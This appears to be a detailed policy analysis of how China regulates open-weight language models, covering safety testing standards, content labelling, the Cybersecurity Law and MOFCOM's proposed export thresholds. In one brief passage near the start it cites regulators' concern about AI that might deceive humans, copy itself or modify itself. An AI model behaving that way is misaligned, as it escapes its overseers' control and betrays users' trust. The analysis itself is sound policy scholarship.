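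The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any other software processes it. Read literally, this definition means a filter on the company's website can't help the model reach 90%. Some of the caution needed to pass therefore has to be in the weights, and if the weights are open, anyone who downloads them gets it too. Excluding the filter makes the test harder to pass, since a filter can make a model look much safer, as it did for R1 in DeepSeek's own tests.

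The 90% pass mark is also an average across all questions. The standard requires only 20 questions on some risks, such as invasion of privacy, so a model that got all 20 wrong in a bank of 2,000 would lose one percentage point. Companies can write their own questions, which tempts them to write easy ones, although regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results.

### How far the tests cover frontier risk

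The 2024 document's paragraph on frontier risk called for providers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the document's assessment chapter covered only training data, generated content and refusals, so a company could comply with the paragraph by saying it had paid attention to these risks.

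The 2025 standard, which companies now use for filing, does not repeat the paragraph in its requirements or in its list of 31 risks, so it covers frontier risk less fully than the standard it replaced. TC260 may have decided that such concerns belong in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

The tests could still catch some dangerous answers. A question about making nerve gas would probably fall under terrorism or harm to people's health, and a model that answered it would lose marks. But this only measures whether the model is willing to answer. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, a tester would have to switch off its refusals, give it tools and a practice network, and let it try.

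Percentages are also a poor way to judge catastrophic risks. A company can apologise for an offensive answer and fix the chatbot, but a single working recipe for a biological weapon could do catastrophic harm even if the model refuses 95% of forbidden questions. The standard is fairly thorough on the problem it was written for, public chatbots producing content that the state prohibits or that harms individuals. It is of very little use to officials deciding whether a powerful model's weights are safe to publish.

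### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The CAC published the labelling rules together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025). The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) require both visible and hidden labels. For instance, a video needs a notice on its opening screen, and its file must contain a hidden record with the provider's name or code and a reference number.

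If a user posts that video on a video-sharing site, the site has to look for the hidden record and add its own notice. If the record is missing but the site finds other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content. Users can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. Companies submit their labelling materials with the filing or security assessment.

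The hidden record, like DeepSeek's keyword filter, normally comes from software around the model. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines can leave that software out, and would break the rules only if they offered the result as a public service without labels.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all these ministry rules but adds little to them on AI. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The article also mentions ethical norms, according to HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), and risk monitoring, according to CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*. Article 20 does not set a test for models or require approval before release.

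The higher fines may matter more to companies. If an ordinary network operator neglects its security duties and the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak, the maximum fine is now 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million. The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, so a chatbot company could also face the higher fines. But an order to suspend its service would probably hurt a large developer more than a fine of 2 million yuan.

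### Uploading weights and running a chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has trained a language model. It could just upload the weights to a public repository, or it could also run a chatbot for the Chinese public.

| Duty | Only uploads the weights | Also runs a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Probably none | Tests its data, answers and refusals, and writes a report |
| CAC filing | Probably none | Files through the local office before launch |
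| Labels | Probably none | Adds visible and hidden labels, and shows the filing number |
| Illegal content | Can't see what users generate | Stops and removes it, corrects the model and reports it |
| Export registration | Checks whether the October notice covers the upload | Does the same for the upload |

The start-up is probably exempt, but the Interim Measures don't mention publishing weights. The best argument for an exemption is that the Measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and a file in a repository generates nothing until someone runs it. A regulator could respond that the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through "other means", and that a public download is one. That reading seems strained, but nothing in the text rules it out. If the start-up added a page where visitors could try the model, it would be offering a service, and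 the exemption would no longer apply.

Suppose a company in Wuhan downloads the weights and builds a homework app for the public. If the Chengdu start-up has filed its model, the Wuhan company may be able to use the simpler local registration. If it hasn't, the Wuhan company probably needs its own national filing, and would have to answer questions about training data it never saw. The 2024 standard was stricter, because it required anyone building on another company's model to use one that had already been filed. The 2025 standard has no such clause among its model requirements. Even so, a start-up that hopes to sell support to Chinese businesses has a good reason to file a model that it could legally upload without filing.

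### The national AI law and open-source rules

China still has no national AI law. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described the plan for a single comprehensive law as stalled. The plan had revived by May 2026, when the State Council called in its annual plan for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It asked the responsible bodies to research and draft such legislation, with review "as circumstances allow", as 陈 (2026) reported in the newspaper Legal Daily in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*.

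On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said again that the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026), a report on the press conference in the business outlet Caixin, gave no date for a draft. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended its session by adopting laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, among others. The only AI vote reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was to ratify the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials promised faster work on AI legislation at least four times between March and November 2026, but the government has not published a draft, so the law is unlikely to settle the open-weight question soon.

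The domestic rules on open source are also limited. According to the newsletter chinapolicy, a voluntary standard, GB/T 44272, has since March 2025 set out how to structure open-source licences and judge whether they are compatible. Another standard, on technical requirements for websites that host open models, is still a draft. Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped write it.

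The CAC's clean-up campaigns, which now extend to open-source communities, have more force because regulators can penalise a host that fails to verify its users' identities, keep emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. A Chinese repository such as ModelScope, which holds about 170,000 models, might therefore have to take down the Chengdu start-up's weights even though the start-up had no duty to file them. The CAC has much less power over Hugging Face, which is American and holds more than two million models.

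## What would the proposed export rules change?

Announcement No. 48 would add China's largest and most capable language models to the export catalogue, so developers would need a licence to transfer them abroad. The ministries propose to grant that licence automatically for open-source releases and to exempt online access. The heaviest new burden would therefore fall on companies that install models on foreign customers' machines. Developers could still publish the weights of a listed model, but they would have to tell the government first.

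### A proposal and an order

MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) published the official text, which contains a proposal and an order, on 16 October. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. Anyone could send comments on the list, thresholds and exemptions to the ministry's security and control bureau until 15 November.

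The order took effect at once. Exporters must register on a ministry website before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October. A company has to register if it sells a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control along with its technology. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. When it registers, the company gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price.

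Registration is less strict than licensing because the announcement requires companies to submit information but contains no procedure for refusing an export. Companies also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's questions and answers, reprinted in full in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). For now, even the technologies that the draft would ban only have to be registered. But a company that registers one of them has told the ministry what it plans to do, and officials could then use other powers to stop the export.

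They have used such powers recently. Manus, a Chinese start-up with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment banned the purchase, as 荣 recounted in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), published in the magazine 南风窗. Manus gave up the deal in August. 荣 thinks the case pushed the government towards the new export rules, which is plausible, since the registration duty now covers changes of control. The case is also evidence that Beijing could block such a sale without the new list.

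The announcement does not list publishing weights among its cases. The closest case it lists is licensing technology for use abroad, because an open licence such as MIT gives foreigners the right to use the model. The required details fit a sale much better than a download, since nobody knows in advance who will download a model or where they live. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account that belongs to the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and another large developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. If its report is right, at least two developers thought it necessary or prudent to register before an open release.

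### Three tests for large models

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests, in 荣's summary of the annex:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure that American rules had used earlier;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

荣 also applied the tests to some of the best-known Chinese models.

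| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | Parameters, and probably ranking | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Parameters | Yes, in an open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Parameters | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes |

The number of parameters is the easiest criterion to check, because anyone who has the model file can count them. The threshold is also easy to avoid, since a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion. A well-trained model of that size might be more capable than a badly trained one of 3 trillion.

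The ranking test would catch that model, but rankings disagree, and 荣's summary doesn't specify which one counts. A model's rank also falls when other companies release better models. A model ranked eighth in October could be twelfth by January, and its developer would no longer need a licence under this test even though the model hadn't changed. An unreleased model has no public rank, so its developer would have to estimate one from internal tests before deciding whether to apply.

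On the other hand, a ranking adjusts to progress automatically. Fixed numbers go out of date, and in a few years many ordinary models may have more than 2 trillion parameters. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Until it did, the parameter test would cover more and more models that nobody considers sensitive.

### How the compute test works

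Developers seldom publish how many operations they used in training, but outsiders can estimate the number by multiplying three figures:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, which gives the 6. Only active parameters count because many of the largest models use a small part of their weights for any one token.

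Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations, about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching the threshold would require more than 400 billion active parameters with the same amount of text, or more than 330 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters.

The model in this example could have 3 trillion parameters in total, which would meet the parameter test, and still be well under the compute threshold. A developer with few chips can build a model that has a very large number of parameters but takes fairly little compute to train, and the parameter test would probably cover more models of that kind than the compute test would.

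The estimate also leaves out the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which developers often do after the main training run. In this stage, the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A company at 8 × 10²⁵ operations after the main run would need to know whether the ministry counts the computing power used for these attempts.

### Banned data, agents and hacking tools

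Under the draft, a model's capability alone would make its export restricted but not banned. Export is banned if the developer trained the model on China's "core data" and uses it to provide services. Core data is the most tightly protected class in Chinese data law and covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. A model trained on "important data", the class below, would be restricted. The data rules apply regardless of a model's size, as 玉渊谭天 points out, so a small model trained on a sensitive government database could face a stricter rule than Kimi K3.

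"Core" and "important" are classes of data in the draft, and a model trained only on ordinary web pages and books would presumably fall into neither, however capable it was. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, blurs this distinction by saying that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted. A reader could easily conclude that China means to ban exports of its best models.

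For agents, the draft looks at both performance and use. Companies would need a licence to export the technology of an agent that meets any one of three standards in 荣's summary:

- it breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps;
- it coordinates at least 60 agents at once, and meets limits on how long they take and how often they agree;
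- it handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds as often when it has to combine three or more.

The proposed rules would ban the export of any such agent built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work.

Another set of conditions covers agents that make decisions in real time, and an agent must meet all of them. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents together, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of humans at standard games. 荣 reads this as a description of military technology, but notes that it might also fit the systems Tencent and NetEase built to play video games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but they might need a licence to hand over the decision-making engine.

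The rest of the list makes the same distinction between a product and the technology behind it. The rules would restrict designs for advanced AI chips, but not finished chips. A company would also need a licence to sell a foreign customer a complete plan for a cluster of 10,000 or more accelerators (the chips that train AI models) or the source code for managing such a cluster.

The entries on hacking are harder to apply. The draft bans exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restricts technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model may be able to do both. RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on MOFCOM's July meetings with companies, describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good at finding vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos model.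 GLM 5.2's weights are already public. If Z.ai's next model could also write working attacks, officials could either treat it as an ordinary large model and license its release automatically, or treat it as banned attack technology. The ministry doesn't explain in its answers when a general model becomes attack technology.

### Four ways to export Kimi K3

If the ministries had adopted the draft unchanged before July 2026, when Moonshot was about to launch Kimi K3, the model would have been restricted because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would not have been banned, assuming Moonshot had used no core data. The company might have wanted to publish the weights, sell access through an API, install the model for a bank in Jakarta, or run it in its own data centre in Malaysia.

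| What Moonshot does | Do the weights leave China? | Licence under the draft | Registration under the present order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Yes | Automatic | Probably |
| Sells API access from servers in China | No | None | None |
| Installs the model at the Jakarta bank | Yes | Ordinary | Yes |
| Runs it on its own cloud in Malaysia | Yes | Automatic | Probably, if a foreign subsidiary gets the right to use it |

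Once Moonshot had its automatic licence and had published the weights, anyone could download K3, including the bank in Jakarta.

API access would need no licence because the weights would stay in China, and the ministry treats apps, websites and online software the same way. It would also exempt "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, even though the weights would leave China if the device were abroad. Officials presumably consider these versions too weak to matter, but the ministry's answers don't define "lightweight".

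Installing K3 on the bank's own machines would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. The catalogue offers little help in predicting their decision. CSET, which translated the July 2025 version, notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials review restricted exports and leaves this to other laws and regulations. Moonshot would also have to check separate rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The two systems run in parallel and only partly overlap, according to the law firm's guide *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026).

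For the data centre in Malaysia, the ministry promises easier treatment, such as an automatic licence, because it considers the risk fairly easy to control when a Chinese company keeps the model on its own cloud. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the same condition, a "self-owned cloud". A start-up that rents servers from Amazon might not qualify, even if it controls the model just as tightly. The final wording of this condition could matter more to smaller developers than the rule on open source, because they can't afford to build data centres abroad.

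The draft would make it easier for Moonshot to release K3 to everyone than to install it for one bank it knows. This makes sense if officials mainly want to stop valuable technology from passing quietly to foreign companies, while keeping the influence and goodwill that China gains from open models. A rule meant mainly to keep dangerous models away from criminals would be unlikely to favor open release, because Moonshot could check the bank but not the people who download the weights. The ministry's explanation includes both aims, but the rules on large models are better suited to keeping technology from foreign companies.

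The draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and Moonshot has already published K3. 荣 concludes that the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real restriction, and that the controls on installing models abroad would affect unpublished ones. Moonshot could probably install the public version of K3 in Jakarta without the proposed licence. If it also handed over unpublished training code or a stronger private version, the exclusion would not cover that material.

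The exclusion does not cover a new model's first release. The weights are not in the public domain until the developer publishes them, so the first upload is an export that needs the automatic licence. Some early descriptions of the draft mention only that open-source technology is exempt, which is misleading because the exemption applies only to models already released.

### How automatic is the licence?

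The ministry's phrase for the automatic licence is 即报即出, roughly "out as soon as you report it". The ministry promises, both in its own text and in the account by 谢 and 黄, that the process will "basically" achieve this. Officials probably added "basically" from habit, though it would also protect them if an application took a week or a month.

Even with automatic licensing, publishing a restricted model without a licence would break the law. Developers would also have to tell officials their plans beforehand, which would give officials time to call and ask them to wait.

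Officials could probably withdraw the automatic licence for open source easily. The licence is a "convenience measure" for certain kinds of export, and the ministry promises to keep adjusting the catalogue. If a new model alarmed officials, they might remove open source from the list of exports that qualify, or exclude models above some higher threshold. Neither change would require a new law from the national legislature.

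The published rules on the automatic licence also contain no safety test. A developer would not have to show that its model refuses to help with weapons or that people can't easily train away its refusals. The licence would therefore let the state know about releases and stop them if it wants. It would make a release safer only if officials asked for more evidence than the draft requires.

### Reactions to the draft

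The proposed rules initially caused alarm. People in the markets and in foreign policy circles asked whether China was closing the door on AI exports, as 玉渊谭天 put it, and 荣's headline described a Chinese "AI ban" that had shaken the world. Some of the foreign start-ups and universities that had built products and research on free Chinese models feared losing them.

The draft's exemptions are inconsistent with the fear that it would end open models. 玉渊谭天 made the same argument on 22 October, citing the registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax. Its report is useful, but it doesn't name the models, give the time registration took or mention any company still waiting. The account belongs to the state broadcaster and was trying to reassure people, so it had every reason to pick two cases that went well.

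Some coverage also made the registrations sound more important than they were. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, calls them an "approval", although the announcement requires only registration. The article is right that DeepSeek's models were available abroad long before October and that ordinary users have little reason to expect that they will lose access.

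Catherine Thorbecke gave a better reply to the alarm in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argued that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. The draft fits her account well, since it would create a formal power to stop releases, with a promise not to use it on most of them. How much this would change depends on the power officials already had. They could already pressure a company in private, and they banned the Manus sale without the new catalogue. But a published rule is easier to use routinely than private conversations, and every developer can see that it applies to them.

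Chinese commentators mostly defended the draft. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that other countries also control technology exports and that the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese technologies. 玉渊谭天 contrasted the draft with American controls that treat countries differently, and praised the Chinese approach as objective and non-discriminatory. The thresholds apply whatever the destination, but exporters have to register the destination country, and the ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body that China launched in July. A Chinese company might well find it easier to send a model to a member than to an American firm.

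Two lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the Dacheng law firm in Beijing, were also positive. They told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting the technical entries on AI since a first draft several months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They still wanted clearer guidance on how to apply the rules. Their clients presumably include companies that must follow the rules, so their approval carries some weight, though they were speaking to a state outlet.

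The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. MOFCOM published a draft of the previous revision in January 2025 and the final version in July. At a similar pace, the AI entries would take effect around the end of April 2027. The ministries could change the thresholds or the treatment of open source before then.

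## Which state bodies decide, and how do they divide the work?

No single body decides whether a Chinese company may release an AI model. The CAC can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public, MOFCOM would gain the power to license exports of the largest models, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, can block a foreign company from buying a model's developer. The Communist Party's leaders can overrule all of them, but Xi's public remarks on open source are too vague to settle a particular case.

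### What each body can do

The interests in this table are inferences from each body's duties and public acts, because ministries don't publish what they argue for in private.

| Body | Power over a release | Main interest (inferred) | A documented act on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and its commissions | Directives that officials must follow | Technological strength without loss of political control | Xi's speech of July 2026 |
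| State Council | Regulations that rank above ministry rules | Economic growth | "AI+" action plan, August 2025 |
| CAC | Filing of public services, clean-up campaigns | Control of online content | 2023 generative AI measures, with six other bodies |
| MOFCOM | Export catalogue and licences | Keeping valuable technology in China without losing trade | Announcement No. 48, with MOST |
| MOST | Joint author of the catalogue | A strong research base | Announcement No. 48, with MOFCOM |
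| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Industrial policy and standards | A software industry that depends less on foreign tools | Co-signed the 2023 measures |
| NDRC | Reviews of foreign investment, economic planning | Keeping strategic companies in Chinese hands | Order against Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 |
| Security services | Investigations of leaks, theft and spying | Preventing leaks and cyberattacks | Ministry of Public Security co-signed the 2023 measures |

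The CAC has a closer link to the leadership than most ministries. Its staff also serve as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, and that office published Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The CAC might therefore find it easier to get the leadership's attention in a dispute with MOFCOM. This is a guess based on the organisation chart, since no public record shows the two arguing over open weights.

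The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has a mainly technical role in export control. Under rules dating from 2009, commerce officials review the trade side of a company's application to export a restricted technology, and science officials review the technology.

MIIT has little formal power over model weights, but it influences open-source software in general. In 2020 it backed the creation of the OpenAtom Foundation, a nonprofit whose founders included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The foundation hosts open-source projects and sits on national standards committees. Xie Shaofeng, who became the foundation's chair in March 2026, had spent two decades at the ministry, according to chinapolicy. Government offices and businesses that worry about depending on one company's software can choose a project the foundation hosts instead. The ministry therefore has a stake in keeping Chinese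 developers interested in open source, and heavy controls on releases could drive some of them away.

The NDRC ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and three months later it published an eight-point plan that included help with AI for developing countries, as Cheung and Wang describe. The two acts are consistent if the agency wants foreigners to use Chinese models without owning the companies that make them. Its work overlaps with MOFCOM's because the two bodies jointly lead the office that reviews foreign investment, which sits inside the NDRC.

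The security services' role is the hardest to determine. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed the 2023 measures, but the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, did not. Outsiders can only guess what the Ministry of State Security advises on open weights.

In the summer of 2026, none of these bodies had a routine way to stop a developer from uploading model weights. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) judged that regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could have it. That was true of weights but too broad for public chatbots, which need a CAC filing before they launch. Export law was the nearest tool for controlling weights, which probably explains why MOFCOM took the lead.

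### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

Fanny Potkin (2026) of Reuters first reported MOFCOM's talks on 7 July, and The Straits Times printed her report in full as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month and discussed limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. MOFCOM led the meetings and NDRC officials attended. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

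Two of the three sources said that the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Only one said that officials had talked about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal a company's AI technology. The same person said that officials had raised restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said that the scope of the limits was still under discussion and that they might apply only to future models.

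Two of the sources also said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Mythos and another model, Fable. Trivium inferred that Beijing wanted a similar power over its own developers. Keeping Chinese models at home would not protect China from Mythos, so the worry explains the talks better if officials expected a Chinese company to build an equally capable model and make it freely available. Trivium warned that American hackers without access to the best American models could use such a model to attack China, and that using it to attack other countries would cause China diplomatic trouble.

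Reuters could not establish how any restrictions would work, or when or whether they would begin. It suggested that a May discussion among Chinese legal experts, which produced a proposal for tiered controls, might offer a hint. None of its sources said that MOFCOM was following that proposal. The ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to requests for comment.

Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported more details, which Reuters relayed in *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) but could not verify. MOFCOM had asked AI companies about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and the transfer abroad of key training data. It had also consulted AI and chip companies on how to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups. Regulators were weighing the companies' replies and might put the new measures into the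 next revision of the export catalogue.

They did revise the catalogue, so the draft of October 2026 offers a check on both reports.

| What officials reportedly raised | Who reported it | What the October draft did |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on overseas access to top models, closed and open | Reuters, from two sources | Left API access alone, but required a licence to install the largest models abroad |
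| Limits on foreigners' downloads of weights | *Financial Times* | Required a licence, but an automatic one |
| Limits on foreign manufacture of Chinese-designed chips | *Financial Times* | Restricted exports of advanced AI chip designs |
| A national security offence for leaks and theft | Reuters, from one source | Nothing |
| Limits on who may fund AI start-ups | Reuters, from one source | Nothing |

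The draft omits only the two ideas that came from a single source. Officials may have dropped them, or the source may have overstated a passing remark. Neither idea would fit in an export catalogue anyway. The National Security Law mostly sets out general duties, so a new offence with real penalties would probably require amending the Criminal Law, which only the national legislature can do.

The government neither confirmed nor denied the Reuters report in the days after it appeared. The Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 8, 2026* (2026), contains no question about the report, although the ministry sometimes omits questions from its transcripts. The next day, a Brazilian outlet asked about open-source AI for developing countries. Mao called open-source and accessible AI "humanity's common asset" and praised DeepSeek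 and Qwen, according to the ministry. A week later, her colleague Lin Jian said that China opposed technology blockades, the technology outlet TMTPost reported. Neither was answering a question about the talks, so their remarks are weak evidence about the talks.

MOFCOM defended open models while it was considering limits on them. Some American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. On 27 July the ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models in this way, in a reply that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In the Chinese text, the spokesperson added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Foreign demand for free Chinese models had become useful to the ministry in its dispute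 with Washington, and strict limits on downloads would have removed that advantage.

### How ministries bargain, and what delay costs

Chinese ministries have the same rank, so none can give orders to another. If two ministries disagree about a rule that both must sign, they have to compromise or take the dispute to the State Council or the Party leadership. Political scientists have called this kind of policymaking "fragmented authoritarianism" since the 1980s.

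Suppose MOFCOM had proposed requiring an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, for every open release of a top model. MOST would have had to agree, since the two ministries write the catalogue together. MIIT might have objected that Chinese developers would lose contributions from abroad. The diplomats would have had to explain the change to countries that had just heard China promise to share its technology. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* similarly warned in July that curbs could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries. An automatic licence gives each body something, because MOFCOM gets advance notice and the releases continue. These positions are inferred from each body's duties, as nobody has published a record of ministries arguing over open weights in 2026.

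The history of the 2023 generative AI measures gives firmer evidence. The CAC published a strict first draft alone, then issued a milder final version jointly with six other bodies, including the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. Those three have more to gain from a growing AI industry than the CAC does, and they probably helped soften the text. But companies and scholars had also commented on the draft, and the public record doesn't show how much of the change came from them and how much from the ministries.

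A united government could have its diplomats advertise open models abroad while its commerce officials prepared controls, so this division of labour isn't in itself evidence of disagreement. Reuters' list of who attended the meetings didn't include MOST, which issued the draft jointly with MOFCOM three months later, so the absence of the CAC and the security services from the list doesn't show that they had no say.

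Delay matters more for open weights than for most products, because nobody can recall a published model. MOFCOM was already consulting companies when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Cheung and Wang note that Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The proposal that would have covered those weights appeared eleven weeks later.

Still, the draft covers 40 technologies and came only four months after the first reported meetings, so the ministries can't have been deadlocked. Officials who badly wanted to stop K3 could also have put pressure on Moonshot privately. The national AI law is a better example of slow progress. It still has no published draft, and it would affect many more agencies.

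### Why officials need companies

Much of what officials want to regulate is a trade secret. MOFCOM can count the parameters of a published model, but it needs Alibaba to tell it how much computing power and what data were used to train a closed one, or how capable the next one will be. The October draft's detailed thresholds for agents presumably came from people who build or test these systems, many of whom work for the companies the rules would cover.

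Those companies gain or lose depending on where the ministry sets a threshold. A developer about to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would welcome a limit of 2 trillion and would have good reason to tell officials that smaller models are harmless. The claim might be true, but officials would find it hard to check without independent tests.

Companies also disagree about what to ask for. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so limits on publishing weights would hurt it less than they would hurt Moonshot. At Alibaba, the technical team wanted to publish weights in full in January 2026 while managers cared more about API revenue, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, cites Moonshot technicians who described a similar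 split between researchers and marketing staff. The advice MOFCOM hears may therefore depend on whether a company sends technical or sales staff.

Some company advocates make their case in public. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argued in June 2025 for relatively light regulation of open-source AI. He proposed classifying it by risk and dividing responsibility among developers, platforms and users, instead of copying the rules for closed models. Fu also holds posts at two universities, so readers who see his argument in an academic setting could easily miss his employer's interest in it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai and a professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Party newspaper People's Daily that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", a position that would leave his company free to do either.

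The best public evidence that companies changed the export rules comes from the two Dacheng lawyers who took part in the consultations. The ministry has not released the earlier draft, so outsiders can't tell which numbers changed or who asked for the changes. The exemption for API access suited all three companies that Reuters named. They may have lobbied for it, but it also follows from the ministry's general test of whether technology leaves China.

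### How much a word from Xi can settle

Alibaba's decision to open Qwen 3.8 may be weaker evidence than it seems for the view, common outside China, that Xi can end any dispute among ministries as soon as he speaks. The company had kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" on Friday 17 July, and on Sunday Alibaba said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist gives Xi's call as the likely reason. But Moonshot had launched K3 to great acclaim on the Thursday, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to respond. A large company also would not normally reverse its plans for a flagship product over a weekend, so the speech may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

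The chair's statement from the conference's high-level meeting called an open-source ecosystem important for spreading the benefits of AI, but it also asked governments to respect companies' independent choices on matters such as intellectual property. The conference did not require companies to publish weights, and a developer could use the statement to defend a closed model.

The speech did not end MOFCOM's consultation either. Four days later, the *Financial Times* reported that regulators were still considering limits on foreign downloads. If the leadership had already decided the question, the ministry would have had little reason to keep consulting companies, unless it was only working out the details. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Xi had also criticised the "overstretching" of national security.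 He was objecting to other countries' limits on sharing technology, while his own commerce ministry was preparing limits that it would justify on security grounds.

Xi could settle such an argument with a clear instruction, but he would first have to hear about it and consider it worth his time, and the ministries would still have to turn his instruction into rules. He might decide that the most capable models need export controls, but he is unlikely to choose between a threshold of 2 trillion parameters and one of 3 trillion. That choice would determine whether a company training a model with 2.5 trillion parameters needs a licence.

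## Why has Beijing allowed open-weight releases so far?

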